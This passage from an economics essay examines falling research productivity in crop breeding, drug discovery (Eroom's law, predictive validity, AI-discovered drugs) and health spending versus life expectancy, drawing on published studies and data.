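Alston and Pardey found that the number of wheat-breeding scientists in the United States has stayed near 200 full-time posts since about 1970. If this count is the right measure of research input, research productivity in wheat fell only 1.9-fold, about as much as the growth rate of yields, instead of 3.8-fold or 11.7-fold. But the count covers only scientists at assistant professor level or above, so it leaves out technicians, laboratories and equipment, which a modern breeding programme uses heavily.

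The unit of output affects the measured decline less than the definition of research input does. Guzey and colleagues point out that yields of all the crops in the data grew linearly, yet Bloom and colleagues measured their growth in percentages. Corn yields about doubled between 1969 and 2009, so measuring progress in bushels per acre would reduce corn's 52-fold fall in research productivity to about 26-fold. Also using the broad definition of research input would reduce the fall to about 6-fold.

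Corn is close to a literal case of linear returns on exponential investment. Yields rose 1.8 bushels an acre each year, and each doubling of seed research came with about 16 more bushels an acre. Under the broad definition of research, effort doubled every 16 or 17 years, and each doubling came with about 30 more bushels an acre.

Fertiliser, as well as better seed, raised yields. According to USDA measures quoted in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, American farms more than tripled their quality-adjusted use of fertiliser between 1948 and 2017. Corn growers raised their nitrogen rates steeply in the 1960s and 1970s and much less afterwards. The ratio treats all the yield gains of the 1960s and 1970s as the result of plant breeding, which makes the later decline look steeper than it was.

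### Maintenance research

Insects and plant diseases evolve, so breeders have to develop new varieties just to keep yields steady. When a new strain of rust, a fungal disease, spreads, a wheat variety that resisted the old strain loses its protection and has to be replaced. Agricultural economists call this work maintenance research. It costs money and produces no measured gain, although yields would fall without it. Alston and Pardey cite American wheat, which farmers moved many miles north and west into new climates while pests and diseases adapted. Keeping yields steady through that move took a continuing supply of new varieties.

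Suppose new pests would cut yields by 1 percent a year if breeders stopped work. Breeders' full contribution is then measured yield growth plus the 1 percent loss they prevent. If measured growth falls from 2 percent to 1 percent a year, it halves, but breeders' full contribution falls by only a third, from 3 percent to 2 percent.

If the yearly loss to pests is constant, this correction can at most cancel the slowdown in yield growth, however large the loss, but not the rise in effort. Corn's 52-fold fall could shrink to 23-fold on the narrow definition, but no further. To explain more than that, the losses that breeders have to offset must have grown. They may have, since weeds and insects have become resistant to several widely used products, but nobody has shown growth on the scale required.

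Alston and Pardey build maintenance into their model by treating knowledge as a stock that wears out. In its simplest form, the stock K loses a share δ each year and gains that year's research R:

K this year = (1 − δ)·K last year + R

If annual research spending R stays constant, the knowledge stock K stops growing once R = δ·K, where δ is the stock's annual depreciation rate. With δ at 5 percent and research spending of 10 a year, the stock levels off at 200, and from then on all research spending goes to offsetting depreciation. Farm productivity depends on K, so it stops growing too. The preferred version for agriculture is more detailed. In it, research takes years to have any effect, reaches its peak effect after decades, and fades out after 35 to 50 years.

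In their model, constant research therefore eventually produces no growth, whereas in Romer's equation it sustains constant percentage growth. Alston and Pardey dispute that researchers have become less productive, but they agree that steady progress takes ever more research.

Their wheat data fit this reading. They estimate that the stock of wheat research grew 4.8-fold, from about $22 million in 1970 to $106 million in 2017, while yields rose by about half. If research caused the whole increase, yields grew as roughly the fourth root of the stock, a power law with strongly diminishing returns.

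They measure breeders' output by counting varieties instead of bushels, and conclude that breeders have kept up their pace. American farmers planted 33 named wheat varieties in 1919 and 186 in 2019. The average age of the varieties in the field, weighted by area, fell from 36.4 years to 9.3. Farmers began using about four new varieties a year in the 1920s, 20 to 30 a year between 1985 and 2004, and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s.

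The number of new varieties per dollar of the research stock declined until the early 1990s, then held steady, and has risen since about 2000. Yields have continued to grow linearly, however, so each new variety adds less to the national average than before. Some new varieties replace ones that pests have overcome, and others suit narrower growing regions. Seed companies may also release more varieties that differ little, although Alston and Pardey report that the number of genetically distinct varieties has also risen.

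### Research with other aims

Not all seed research aims at higher yields. American farmers began planting herbicide-tolerant crops widely in the late 1990s. These crops let a farmer spray one weedkiller over a growing field, which mainly saves labour and ploughing. Insect-resistant corn and cotton make their own insecticide, so they need less spraying. If the benefit is a lower cost per acre, the research adds to measured effort but the gain does not appear in the yield.

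Bloom and colleagues deliberately include this work because weeds and insects destroy part of the harvest, so a plant that withstands them raises yields indirectly. This only partly justifies including it, since a farmer who already controlled weeds well gains few bushels from an easier method.

Wheat provides a better test because American farmers grew no genetically engineered wheat commercially between 1969 and 2009. Research productivity in wheat still fell nearly 12-fold on the narrow definition, so engineered traits cannot explain the fall. Wheat breeders also work on baking quality, however, so not all of their effort is aimed at yield.

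If all corn seed research in 1969 was aimed at raising yields, that share would have had to fall to about 2 percent by 2009 for research productivity to have stayed constant. Even if two thirds of the 2009 effort went to other goals, research productivity still fell 17-fold.

### Farm productivity in place of yield

Total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for both cheaper production and extra fertiliser, because it counts all of a farm's inputs, including machinery and chemicals. Clancy, in *Is Technological Progress Slowing?*, describes it as the equivalent of yield for a farm that uses many inputs instead of just land. A seed that saves labour raises TFP even if the harvest stays the same, and a larger harvest that comes from using more fertiliser raises TFP less than yield. However, economists have to weight each input by its share of costs and adjust for quality, and no simple physical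 measurement can check their choices.

Measuring total factor productivity (TFP) instead of yield gives a similar result. American farm output grew 1.49 percent a year between 1948 and 2011 while total input use hardly grew, according to USDA's *Agricultural Productivity Growth in the United States* (2015). Nearly all of that growth therefore came from TFP, which rose about as fast as the four crops' yields (1.5 percent a year). Bloom and colleagues compared farm TFP with research spending in the 2020 version of their paper, and Alston and Pardey did the same with their own data. In both comparisons, productivity growth slowed while research spending rose, so the ratio of growth to spending fell.

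Alston and Pardey still object to the ratio. They cite tests on public farm research in which assuming that research has an immediate and permanent effect gave a negative estimate, implying that more knowledge lowers productivity. Models with long delays between research and its effects fitted much better. They also cite a survey of 3,426 estimates from 492 studies, which found that the financial return on agricultural research was as high as ever.

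Research can earn high financial returns even as its productivity falls. A 1 percent gain is worth more on a large harvest than on a small one, so it can justify a much larger research budget. This also helps explain why the money went to corn and soybeans, which cover far more American land than any other crop. Schnitkey and colleagues expect seed companies to keep concentrating on them.

Part of the slowdown in farm productivity growth may come from lower public research spending rather than from research becoming harder. USDA's *World Agricultural Output Growth Continues to Slow* links the long-term decline in TFP growth to lower public spending on agricultural research in high-income countries, along with slow adoption and trade barriers. Private firms have taken over much of the development of new farm technology in the United States, but they have less reason to pay for work they cannot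 sell, such as basic plant science. If lower public spending is a cause, its effect could last for decades after spending recovers.

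## New drugs and the cost of finding them

New drugs are easier to count than new ideas because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve each one before it can be sold in the United States, and the agency's records go back decades. Until about 2010, the FDA approved 20 to 30 new drugs in a typical year, while the industry's research spending multiplied. The total number of drugs ever approved therefore grew roughly linearly, much as corn yields did in bushels, while spending rose exponentially.

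### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell, an analyst at the investment firm Sanford Bernstein, and three co-authors reported in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* that the number of FDA approvals per billion dollars of R&D, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They named this pattern Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards.

Their ratio divides the yearly number of new molecular entities and new biologics by the yearly R&D spending of drug and biotechnology companies, in constant dollars. The drugs counted have an active ingredient that the FDA has not approved before, so a new dose of an old drug does not count. Biologics are large molecules, such as antibodies, that are mostly grown in living cells. The spending includes money spent on drugs that failed, which is most of it.

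Halving every nine years for 60 years means a fall by a factor of 2^(60/9), or about 100. Scannell's later essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, gives the same figure, while the 2012 paper put it at about 80. Because a drug takes many years to develop, the 2012 paper also compared each year's approvals with spending five years earlier. The slope hardly changed, since spending had grown fairly steadily.

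Bloom and colleagues express the same fact in terms of research productivity, starting in 1970. They measured research effort by dividing R&D spending, taken from the annual survey of PhRMA, the trade association of the large drug companies, by the wage of skilled workers. Research effort rose 9-fold. Research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007 but then partly recovered, so the overall fall by 2014 was 5-fold. The end year matters a good deal because the FDA approved 18 new drugs in 2007 and 41 in 2014.

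Eroom's law implies a steeper fall between 1970 and 2007, about 17-fold. The choice of deflator could account for most of the difference. If skilled wages rose 1 percent a year faster than prices, an 11-fold fall measured with a wage deflator would become a 16-fold fall with a price deflator.

Bloom and colleagues measured output as percentage growth for chips and crops, but as the number of approvals each year for drugs. They call the drug measure the conservative choice. A steady number of approvals, like corn's steady gain in bushels, is a shrinking share of the total, so using percentage growth would have made the decline look worse. The 5-fold fall for drugs is therefore not comparable with the 18-fold fall for chips.

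### Four proposed causes

Scannell and his co-authors proposed four causes, one of which they called the "better than the Beatles" problem. Songwriters would struggle if listeners never tired of the Beatles and could play all their records for free. Drug companies face a similar problem because a drug gets cheaper when its patent expires but remains just as effective. Generic copies often settle at about a tenth of the branded price, and they now make up more than 90 percent of American prescriptions, up from about a third in 1994. Companies had launched nearly all of the antidepressants by the early 1990s, so a new one has to compete with cheap generics that doctors already know.

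Scannell and Bosley (2016) point out in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that good old drugs reduce the value of undiscovered drugs without making them harder to find, which is different from running out of discoveries. The older drugs also push research towards diseases where it has a poor record, such as advanced Alzheimer's.

The second cause is the "cautious regulator". In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe. Later scandals led to further requirements, and regulators rarely dropped any. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell told Pablo Lubroth that he might now rename this cause, because the current name seems to suggest that the regulator is to blame for what society expects. Few people would want to return to 1950, when doctors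 experimented on patients much more freely.

The third is the tendency to "throw money at it". Research had been very profitable and a big budget carried prestige, so companies responded to problems by adding staff and money. The industry's net income was about twice its R&D spending in the early 1960s and is now less than its R&D spending. Scannell thinks this habit has weakened since returns began to fall around 2000. It persists in cancer research, where high American prices have drawn in so much capital that many drug candidates are aimed at the same few targets.

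The last cause is too much faith in basic research and brute force. In the 1980s and 1990s, chemists learned to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per person per year, and automated screening later made it about ten times cheaper to test them against a protein. Yet the odds that a drug entering human trials would reach the market did not improve.

The 2012 paper did not estimate how much each of these causes contributed to the fall, and Scannell conceded in a later essay that the literature lists many explanations without ranking them well enough.

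### Predictive validity

Scannell's later work focused on the last cause. Before a company tries a drug on people, it tests candidates on models, such as proteins in a dish, cells, or mice with an artificial version of a disease. Scannell and Bosley define a model's predictive validity as how closely its ranking of candidates matches the ranking a more definitive later test would give, the ultimate test being success in patients. They express it as a correlation, ρ, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a useless one.

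In their mathematical version, each candidate has a score in the laboratory and a true quality in patients. Both follow a bell curve, and ρ links them. A company that tests 10,000 compounds for every one it keeps can set its cut-off at the top ten-thousandth, so more testing means a higher cut-off. For a candidate with a laboratory score of y standard deviations above average, the expected quality in patients is ρ·y. The chance that it is good enough is

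1 − Φ((q − ρ·y) / √(1 − ρ²))

where q is the quality a successful drug needs and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. Suppose that one candidate in a hundred is good enough, which makes q 2.33. The formula then gives these results for a candidate right at the cut-off.

| Compounds tested for each one kept | Correlation with patients (ρ) | Chance that the candidate is good enough |
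|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 30% |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 2.8% |

Scannell and Bosley found that, across much of the range they examined, a change of 0.1 in the correlation, such as from 0.5 to 0.6, matters more than a tenfold change in the number of compounds tested. In places it offsets a hundredfold change. With a very poor model, testing ten times as many compounds achieves almost nothing. In their simulations, one test with a correlation of 0.9 needed 14 candidates for each good drug it found, while three tests in series with correlations of 0.6 needed 70.

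Most people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as experimental noise, if they could measure it at all. The number of compounds tested per week is easy to measure and report to managers, which may be one reason companies invested so heavily in increasing it.

Scannell and Bosley use this result to explain Eroom's law. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure were good at picking out drugs that worked in people. Those drugs became cheap generics, so companies had little reason to keep using the models. The models still in commercial use are for diseases that lack good treatments, often because their models are poor. The average validity of models in use would therefore have fallen, and even a small fall could cancel a huge gain in speed.

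Companies also have weak incentives to build better models, because once a firm publishes early results in patients, its rivals can make drugs against the same target without paying for the model used to find it.

The arithmetic is sound, but the claim that average validity fell between 1950 and 2010 is still a hypothesis. Nobody can run a large sample of candidates, including the bad ones, through a model and then through patients, so no data series tracks validity over that period. Scannell and Bosley criticise the popular explanation that researchers picked the "low hanging fruit" first, because it infers that the remaining drugs are harder to find from the decline in research efficiency. Their own account has a similar problem until someone measures validity independently. The best evidence for it is the record of older, slower methods. Scannell recalls that James Black's work on beta-blockers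 in the 1960s relied on pieces of beating guinea-pig heart. Such tests handled few compounds, but each result reflected several aspects of the biology at once.

### What one new drug costs

The quickest way to estimate the cost of a drug is to invert Eroom's ratio, the number of drugs approved per billion dollars spent. In *Talking About Eroom's Law*, the blogger tlint101 divided FDA approvals by PhRMA's spending figures and got about 0.4 drugs per billion dollars for 2012–2015, or $2.5 billion per drug. Studies that add up the costs of individual drugs disagree widely. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* gives a range of published estimates from $161 million to $4.54 billion.

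*Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* compares two of the best-known estimates of the cost of developing a new drug, which differ mainly in whose drugs they cover. Wouters and colleagues found usable public records for 63 of the 355 drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018, mostly from small and mid-sized companies. They estimated a median cost of $985 million and a mean of $1.34 billion. DiMasi and colleagues used confidential data on 106 products from ten large companies and estimated about $2.8 billion. Large companies may spend more on trials, and DiMasi's team also assumed that fewer drugs succeed at each stage.

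The estimated cost of a new drug depends heavily on assumptions about failure and time. Suppose a company spends $100 million on each candidate and one in eight wins approval. Each approved drug then costs $800 million. If the company spent the money an average of seven years before approval, and investors could have earned 10 percent a year elsewhere, the cost rises to 800 × 1.1^7, or about $1.56 billion. With a success rate of one in ten, it is $1.95 billion. Forgone returns make up 49 percent of the total in this example and from 33 to 51 percent in published studies.

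The public records leave out most drugs, and outsiders cannot check the confidential records. Measuring a trend in cost requires applying one method repeatedly to similar companies, so the gap between the Wouters and DiMasi estimates is not evidence that drugs have become cheaper to develop.

### Approvals and spending since 2010

Eroom's law stopped holding around 2010, according to *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), by Ringel, Scannell and two colleagues. Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020), summarising the finding in *Journal Club*, wrote that costs appeared to have stabilised over the following decade. Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has since "bumped around flat".

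The FDA's drug centre approved an average of 48 new drugs a year from 2021 to 2025, more than twice the 22 a year of 2006–2010. The yearly totals were 50, 37, 55, 50 and 46, according to the chemical industry society SCI. In *Every breakthrough in medicine in 2026... so far*, Hume (2026) counted 46 approvals by mid-October 2026. At that pace the year would end close to the record of 59, set in 2018.

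PhRMA's member companies spent about $51 billion on R&D in 2010 and $102 billion in 2021, an increase of roughly 60 percent after inflation. Approvals per constant dollar have therefore risen by perhaps a third. Part of this gain may not be real, because the FDA count includes drugs from small biotechnology firms that do not belong to PhRMA and have become more important. AbbVie and AstraZeneca also left PhRMA in 2022 and 2023, so later surveys exclude their spending while the FDA count still includes their drugs.

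The delay between spending and approval makes the current cost per drug hard to estimate. Dividing the $102 billion spent in 2021 by 48 approvals gives $2.1 billion per drug, but much of the work on those drugs was done years earlier, when budgets were smaller. Dividing 2010 spending, in 2021 dollars, by the same 48 approvals gives $1.3 billion. The true figure is probably between the two, and the 48 approvals do not include the drugs that will come from today's larger budgets.

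The size of the recovery also depends on the starting point. The trade publication Pink Sheet noted that the FDA approved 120 new drugs from 2016 to late 2018, against 122 in 1996–1998. The 1990s figure was unusually high because a 1992 law had let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, who cleared a backlog. Approvals had therefore only returned to their 1990s peak, on a much larger budget.

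A growing share of new drugs are for rare diseases. Of the 46 approved in 2025, 25 had orphan status, the American designation for drugs that treat rare conditions (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*). Ringel and his co-authors found that the number of eligible patients per new drug has fallen. The shift toward rare diseases fits the argument about predictive validity, because when a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can identify the patients who share it and build a model around the same fault. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases that have many causes.

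A drug for a few hundred people adds as much to the count as one for millions. Bloom and colleagues note that only two or three of each year's new drugs become commercial successes, and say they would have preferred to measure each drug's importance. Hume counts 23 drugs with new mechanisms among the 46 approved in 2026. One of the 23 is daraxonrasib, which doubled median survival in patients whose pancreatic cancer had progressed after earlier treatment. The drug centre's count also leaves out vaccines and gene therapies, which another part of the FDA approves, so it excludes the Covid-19 vaccines.

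Years of healthy life gained would be a better measure of output, but Scannell doubts that anyone can measure them precisely, because doctors take years to learn how best to use a new drug. Company profits are easier to measure. By that standard the industry did well until about 2000, because growing sales covered the rising cost of each drug. Returns on R&D have fallen since then and in recent years were probably lower than investors require, although the new weight-loss drugs may have raised them a little.

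### Drugs designed with AI

*How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) is an early count of trial results for drugs that AI had helped to find. In Phase I, which mainly tests safety and dose in a small group, 21 of 24 succeeded, compared with the industry's usual rate of 40 to 65 percent. In Phase II, which tests whether a drug works in patients, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the usual rate.

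If the Phase I advantage is real and later success rates hold, AI would raise the number of approvals per drug entering trials by at least a third. The Phase II sample is too small to show much, because 4 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 12 to 74 percent. The AI companies may also have chosen well-understood targets, which would raise their success rate whatever method they used.

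Scannell's argument would predict a gain in Phase I without one in Phase II. AI is good at designing molecules with suitable chemical properties, which helps a drug pass safety tests. Whether the molecule treats the disease depends on the biology, and the data on that often come from the same poor models. Scannell told Lubroth that feeding such data to AI "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He calls the most optimistic forecasts preposterous but expects more from companies that start with human data or realistic models and then use AI to test more candidates on them. The table above supports this, since more testing helps far more when the correlation with patients is already high.

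## Healthcare spending and longer life

Length of life is a broader measure of medical progress than the number of new drugs, because it also reflects surgery, hospital care and prevention. Statisticians summarise it as life expectancy at birth, the average age newborns would reach if they faced the current year's death rates all their lives. After 1950, life expectancy in the United States rose by about 1.8 years per decade, while the economy grew and healthcare's share of it increased.

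Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, report that healthcare rose from 5.2 percent of U.S. consumption and government purchases in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. These purchases grew about 2.3 percent a year per person after inflation, so health spending per person rose about ninefold. Life expectancy rose by 8.6 years over the same period, or about 2.7 years for each doubling of health spending.

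In 2024, US healthcare spending was $15,474 per person, or 18.0 percent of GDP, according to the American Medical Association. CRFB's *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise* reports that government actuaries expect that share to reach 20.6 percent by 2034.

The table uses the yearly series in *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026). The figure for 1900 covers only the states that registered deaths at the time.

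| Period | Life expectancy at start | Life expectancy at end | Gain per decade (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1950 | 47.3 | 68.2 | 4.2 |
| 1950–1980 | 68.2 | 73.7 | 1.8 |
| 1980–2010 | 73.7 | 78.7 | 1.7 |
| 2010–2024 | 78.7 | 79.0 | 0.2 |

In 2002 the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel reported that women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest figure each year had risen along a nearly straight line since 1840, by 2.4 years a decade. This record had passed every biological limit that forecasters had repeatedly proposed.

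### Gros's logarithmic claim

In *Pushing the complexity barrier*, the physicist Claudius Gros (2012) compares this line with health spending, which has grown roughly exponentially for at least half a century. He models progress as proportional to resources raised to a power α, so returns are sub-linear when α is below 1. He concludes that the returns to health spending are logarithmic, which corresponds to an α of zero. In his account, the early gains came from simple hygiene and the next ones from vaccines and antibiotics, while recent gains have taken massive investment in drugs and medical technology.

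The trend in record life expectancy is weak evidence for this. Record life expectancy rose at about the same pace before 1950, when medicine cost little, as it did afterwards, when spending multiplied. That could be because expensive medicine took over as cheaper sources of progress ran out, as Gros believes, or because spending mattered little all along.

The result also depends on the unit, because a steady percentage fall in death rates produces a linear rise in life expectancy. An adult's yearly risk of dying rises steeply with age. Among white American women in 2024, it was 0.9 percent at 63 and 4.1 percent at 80, doubling about every eight years. Halving the death rate at every age would give each woman the risk of someone nearly eight years younger and add a little less than eight years to her life expectancy. If death rates fell 2 percent a year, they would halve every 35 years, and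 life expectancy would rise by about two years a decade.

American returns on health spending follow a power law when measured by death rates. The age-adjusted death rate, which corrects for population ageing, fell from 1,446 per 100,000 in 1950 to 869 in 2000. Each doubling of health spending came with a fall of about 15 percent in this rate. Returns still diminish strongly, but the exponent is about 0.23 instead of zero.

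Gros also concludes that funding agencies should prefer many small projects to a few large ones, because splitting the money gives a larger total when returns are sub-linear. This follows only if the small projects produce different results that add up. A curve for a whole society over 50 years is weak evidence about the returns on a single grant.

### Other causes of longer life

Health spending did not cause all of the 8.6-year gain. Richer people eat better, live in better housing and stay in school longer, so income can raise both spending and life expectancy. Cleaner air and water also helped. Comparisons between patients, however, make care look less useful than it is, because doctors spend the most on the sickest people.

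Smoking alone can change life expectancy by years. American women outlived men by 2.0 years in 1900 and by 7.8 years in 1975. Arias and colleagues attribute the widening to heart disease and lung cancer in men, largely because men took up smoking earlier and in greater numbers. The gap narrowed to 4.8 years by 2010. Some of the gains in life expectancy that accompanied higher health spending in those decades came from people quitting smoking.

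Rising medical prices make the growth in care look larger than it was. Between 1950 and 2000 the official index of medical prices rose about 17-fold, while consumer prices overall rose sevenfold. Adjusting for medical prices instead of consumer prices reduces the ninefold rise in spending to about fourfold, so each doubling of care came with about 4.5 more years of life instead of 2.7. This adjustment probably goes too far, because price indexes miss much of the improvement in treatment. David Cutler and colleagues found in 1998 that the price of treating a heart attack had fallen once they allowed for patients' longer survival.

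Health spending grew 7.3 percent in 2025, and MedTech Dive reports that the government's actuaries attribute most of this growth to people using more care rather than to higher prices.

### The slowdown since 2010

American life expectancy was 78.7 years in 2010 and 78.8 in 2019. It fell to 76.4 in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and recovered to a record 79.0 in 2024. If it had kept rising by 1.8 years a decade after 2010, it would have been about 81.2 in 2024. Tsai (2026) reports in *Provisional Data* that the death rate fell 4.6 percent in 2025, to a record low of 689.2 per 100,000.

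Slower growth in spending may explain part of the stall. Spending per person rose only about 30 percent after inflation between 2010 and 2024. At the earlier rate of 2.7 years per doubling, that would have added about one year to life expectancy, but the actual gain was 0.3 years. Rising drug deaths and the end of the rapid fall in heart disease deaths account for much of the stall in the 2010s. Much of the recovery also came from outside ordinary medical care. Fewer deaths from unintentional injuries, a category that includes most drug overdoses, accounted for 45 percent of the improvements that raised life expectancy in 2024, compared with 9 percent for heart disease and 6.5 percent for cancer.

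In Europe, too, life expectancy gains slowed after 2011 in every country studied except Norway, according to *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021*. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) tracked 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. In the average region, men's life expectancy rose by about 100 days a year in the 1990s and 2000s but by only 65 days a year in the 2010s. For women, the yearly gain fell from 72 days in the 1990s to 40 in the 2010s. The slowdown coincided with worsening death rates at ages 55 to 74, particularly in Germany and France.

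Gains in life expectancy slowed much less in the regions where people live longest, which Bonnet and colleagues take as a sign that life expectancy can keep rising. Their figures support this better for men than for women. In the 2010s the highest regional life expectancy rose by 96 days a year for men and 48 for women. The gain for women is about 1.3 years a decade, roughly half the pace Oeppen and Vaupel found.

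In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) estimated how long people born in each year from 1939 to 2000 will live in 23 rich countries. Unlike life expectancy for a single year, this measure does not fall in a crisis if the people then alive go on to live long lives. In the leading country, life expectancy rose by about 0.46 years with each birth year between 1900 and 1938. Using six forecasting methods, the researchers estimated later gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, 37 to 52 percent smaller.

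Some of the methods had underestimated the lifespans of people born between 1919 and 1938, whose deaths are mostly on record. For the leading country, errors of that size would account for between 13 and 79 percent of the gap between the old trend and the new forecasts, depending on the method. The forecasts may therefore be too pessimistic, but more than half of the slowdown comes from deaths before age five, which are already on record. Those deaths have fallen so far that little room remains for further gains. At 2024 death rates, only 656 of every 100,000 American newborns would die before their fifth birthday, and preventing all of those deaths would add about half a year to life expectancy.

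### Average cost and the last dollar

The average cost of an added year of life is the rise in spending over a period divided by the years gained. Cutler, Rosen and Vijan (2006), in *The Value of Medical Spending in the United States, 1960–2000*, found that a newborn's life expectancy rose by 6.97 years over those four decades, while lifetime medical spending rose by about $69,000 after inflation. They credited half of the gain to medical care, which makes the cost $69,000 / (0.5 × 6.97), or about $19,900 per year of life. Within that period, the cost rose from $7,400 in the 1970s to $36,300 in the 1990s. For people aged 65, it rose from $46,800 to $145,000 over the same decades.

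Under logarithmic returns, the marginal cost of a year of life, meaning the cost per year gained from a little extra spending, is much higher than the average cost. Medicine can therefore be excellent value on average even when the last dollar spent achieves little. Suppose that each doubling of lifetime spending adds three years of life. A rise from $100,000 to $800,000 then adds nine years, at an average cost of about $78,000 each. At $800,000, the marginal cost is about $185,000 per year gained.

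The best evidence on how additional healthcare spending affects health is the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which the research organisation RAND ran in six parts of the United States between 1974 and 1982. It randomly assigned families to insurance plans that left them to pay nothing, 25 percent, 50 percent or 95 percent of their medical bills, up to a yearly limit tied to income. Families took part for three or five years. Because assignment was random, differences in health between the groups were unlikely to come from income or earlier illness.

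People with free care spent about 45 percent more than those in the 95 percent plan, yet the average participant was no healthier. Poorer people who were already ill were an exception, as free care improved their blood pressure control. Cost sharing reduced useful and unnecessary care by about the same proportion, so patients did not drop only the least valuable treatments.

The experiment excluded people over 65, who account for most deaths, and was too small and too short to detect modest effects on mortality. Finkelstein and McKnight (2005) studied Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans that began in 1966, and found no measurable effect on deaths among the elderly in its first ten years. Both studies compare people who had access to the same treatments, so neither measures the value of inventing better ones.

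Hall and Jones estimated the marginal cost from long-run trends instead. They first divide an age group's health spending by its deaths. If a group spends $5,000 a person and one person in 100 dies each year, it spends $500,000 per death. If 1 percent more spending cuts deaths by 0.25 percent, saving one more life costs $500,000 / 0.25, or $2 million. The table gives some of their estimates in 2000 dollars.

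| Age | Cost of saving a life, 1950 | Cost of saving a life, 2000 | Cost per year of life, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | $10,000 | $590,000 | $8,000 |
| 40–44 | $160,000 | $1,890,000 | $52,000 |
| 60–64 | $50,000 | $880,000 | $47,000 |
| 80–84 | $40,000 | $750,000 | $125,000 |

These figures assume that medical technology and spending caused two thirds of the fall in deaths from causes other than accidents and homicides. If the true share is half, each cost in 2000 is about a third higher. The trends also reflect both extra spending and better medicine, which makes the last dollar look more productive than in RAND's results.

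### Research on cancer and heart disease

Bloom and colleagues measured medical research one disease at a time. Their measure of output, years of life saved, is a product of three terms:

years saved = share of deaths from the disease × years lost per death × percentage fall in its death rate

If a disease causes a quarter of deaths, each of those deaths shortens a life by 10 years, and the disease's death rate falls by 2 percent, the gain is 0.25 × 10 × 0.02 = 0.05 years of life per person, or 50 years per 1,000 people.

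Research budgets are hard to divide among diseases, so the measure of research input is the number of papers in PubMed, a database of medical research, that list the disease as a subject heading. A narrower measure counts only papers on clinical trials. The cancer figures cover 1975–2006 and the heart disease figures 1968–2011.

| Disease | Research counted | Rise in research | Fall in years saved per paper |
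|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | All papers | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| All cancers | Clinical trials | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer | All papers | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold |
| Breast cancer | Clinical trials | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease | All papers | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold |
| Heart disease | Clinical trials | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold |

For heart disease, the years of life saved annually hardly changed, so nearly all of the decline in research productivity comes from the growth in research. For all cancers combined, the years of life saved annually nearly tripled, almost keeping up with the growth in the number of papers.

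Research productivity for cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then began to fall. The number of years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial paper on cancer fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. For breast cancer, it fell from about 16 to less than one. Measuring from 1985 therefore gives a much steeper decline than measuring from 1975. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields may become easier to find before they become harder to find.

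Screening may have produced part of this rise and fall. The cancer death rates are calculated from five-year survival after diagnosis. A woman who dies of breast cancer at 70 counts as a death within five years if doctors found the tumour at 67, but as a survivor if a scan found it at 64, even though she lived no longer. Mammography spread quickly in the United States in the 1980s, so five-year survival would have improved faster for a while even without better treatment.

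Counting papers is also a rough way to measure effort. If researchers now publish more papers for the same amount of work, the measure overstates the growth in research effort and the fall in productivity. For heart disease, the output includes people who never fell ill. Some of them stayed well because they did not smoke, which may not be a result of the research.

### Why spending more can still make sense

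Hall and Jones argue that people should spend a larger share of their income on health as they grow richer, even if each extra year of life costs more. A third car adds less to a person's well-being than the first, but extra years of life do not lose value in the same way, because they give a person more time to enjoy everything else.

In their simplest model, lifetime well-being is life expectancy multiplied by well-being per year, and people divide their income between health and other consumption. If s is the share that goes to health, the best choice satisfies

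s / (1 − s) = η_h / η_c

η_h is the percentage gain in life expectancy from 1 percent more health spending, and η_c is the percentage gain in yearly well-being from 1 percent more consumption. As people get richer, η_c falls. If η_h falls more slowly, the best share of income to spend on health rises.

Their baseline sets well-being per year at b − 1/c, where c is consumption and b is a constant, which gives η_c = 1/(b·c − 1). If η_h is 0.05 and b·c is 5, then η_c is 0.25 and the best health share is 17 percent. If consumption then doubles, η_c falls to 0.11, the best share rises to 31 percent, and the value of one more year of life rises from four times annual consumption to nine times.

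In most of their simulations, which use estimates for the American economy, the optimal share of spending on health exceeds 30 percent by 2050, within a range of 23 to 45 percent. Returns still diminish sharply, with life expectancy reaching only about 81.5 years by that year. They also estimate that saving a 40-year-old's life cost $1.9 million in 2000, slightly below the usual $2 million to $9 million range of estimates for what Americans would pay to avoid a death.

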